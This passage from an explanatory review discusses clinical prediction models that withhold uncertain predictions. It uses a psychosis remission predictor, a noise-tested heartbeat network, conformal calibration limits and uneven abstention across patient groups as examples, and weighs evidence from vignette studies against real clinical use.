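van Opstal, Kia and colleagues (2024), in *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor*, give a clinical example of the trade-off. Their neural network predicts whether a patient with a first episode of psychosis will be in remission after four or ten weeks of treatment. It estimates its uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, and a set of rules combines this with the predicted probability. The result is one of seven verdicts, which range from "definite remission" to "definite no-remission", with "unsure" in the middle. The table gives medians over six versions of the task, which differ in when the model predicts and how much data it has.

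| Predictions the clinician uses | Share of patients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 61% |
| All except "unsure" | 90% | 67% |
| Only "probable" and "definite" | 48% | 86% |
| Only "definite" | 16% | 95% |

If clinicians want 95% accuracy, they can use the model's predictions for only about one patient in six. Using half the predictions gives 86% accuracy, which van Opstal and colleagues consider potentially useful in practice.

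These gains should be treated with some caution. In the four-week version that used only data from the start of treatment, 250 of the 371 patients went into remission. Predicting remission for everyone would have been right for 67% of patients, compared with 65% for the model without abstention. Leaving out the "unsure" patients raised the model's accuracy to 70% on the remaining 88%. This implies that the model was right for only about 28% of the "unsure" patients, fewer than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

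The levels may not be strictly comparable, because the first uses the network's raw probabilities and the others use probabilities adjusted for uncertainty. The ten-week versions had only 72 patients, so the "definite" verdicts covered about 12 people. All the results in the table come from cross-validation within one trial, so they don't show how well the limits would work at a new clinic.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

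A model that abstains when it is uncertain relies on uncertainty estimates that may fail when the data change. Bench calibrated the heartbeat network with the Venn–Abers method and tested it on 15,377 recordings, with and without added noise. The following accuracies, calculated from the published counts, are for the predictions that remain when the model withholds the half closest to 50%.

| Recordings | Accuracy on all | Accuracy on the half it keeps |
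|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 91% |
| With added noise | 57% | 57% |

On the original recordings, abstaining removed most of the errors. On the noisy ones, it removed none of the extra errors, because the network was wrong just as often when it was confident as when it was not. The noise was artificial and fairly strong, but a cheap or badly fitted sensor could cause similar problems. A clinic that had chosen its limit from the first row would expect 91% accuracy and get 57%. The rule would also miss errors shared by every member of an ensemble.

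A conformal guarantee doesn't remove the problem. Like the Venn–Abers guarantee, it no longer applies when the patients change, and it is an average over possible calibration sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians may therefore rely on calibration sets that are too small. For a 90% guarantee, the coverage that a hospital actually gets has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points with 20 calibration cases, compared with 1 point with 1,000. (Here coverage means the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer.)

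### Who gets no prediction

The patients without a prediction may mostly come from groups with little training data. In the kidney injury example, the expected intervals were widest for Asian patients. A hospital that withheld every prediction with an interval wider than 20 points would therefore withhold a much larger share of predictions for Asian patients than for White patients.

This is not necessarily worse for them, because an unreliable prediction could do more harm than none, and review by a good specialist may be better than either. But if review means a long wait, or an overworked doctor with no extra information, the model mainly benefits the groups the hospital already served best. Van Opstal and colleagues do not report which patients their model withheld predictions for, and 87% of the patients who started the trial were white.

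Abstention can also be uneven between sick and healthy patients. In Bench's original recordings, the simple rule withheld 68% of those with atrial fibrillation and 39% of those without. The 91% accuracy therefore applies to patients among whom the disease is much less common than in the clinic as a whole. A hospital can detect both kinds of unevenness by reporting coverage and accuracy separately for each patient group, and for patients with and without the disease.

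### From vignettes to patients

Most of these experiments used written cases or simulated tasks. These are good for testing whether a display changes decisions, because researchers can assign the display at random and know the right answers. They can also present wrong advice without endangering anyone.

These experiments are much less informative about the size of the effect in a clinic. Researchers set the advice to be wrong in a fifth of the cases in the skin lesion experiment and a quarter in the X-ray study. If a real tool were wrong for 2% of patients, doctors would have less practice at catching its errors but would also encounter fewer of them. The general practitioners also knew that the AI was fictitious and that no patient would suffer. The physicians who treated fictitious patients saw only a label and an outcome, while doctors in a clinic can examine the patient and order tests.

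*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* examined records from practice and found that physicians changed about 30% of 159,630 automated reports. Physicians with less than 15 years of experience changed 25%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 42%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28%. These rates don't show how many of the changes were correct, or how many of the unchanged reports were wrong.

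Jackson and colleagues found only two studies in real clinical settings and only one that followed decisions over time. A hospital could test whether stated uncertainty helps patients by randomly assigning doctors to see a calibrated model's risk estimates with or without intervals, then comparing their patients' outcomes.
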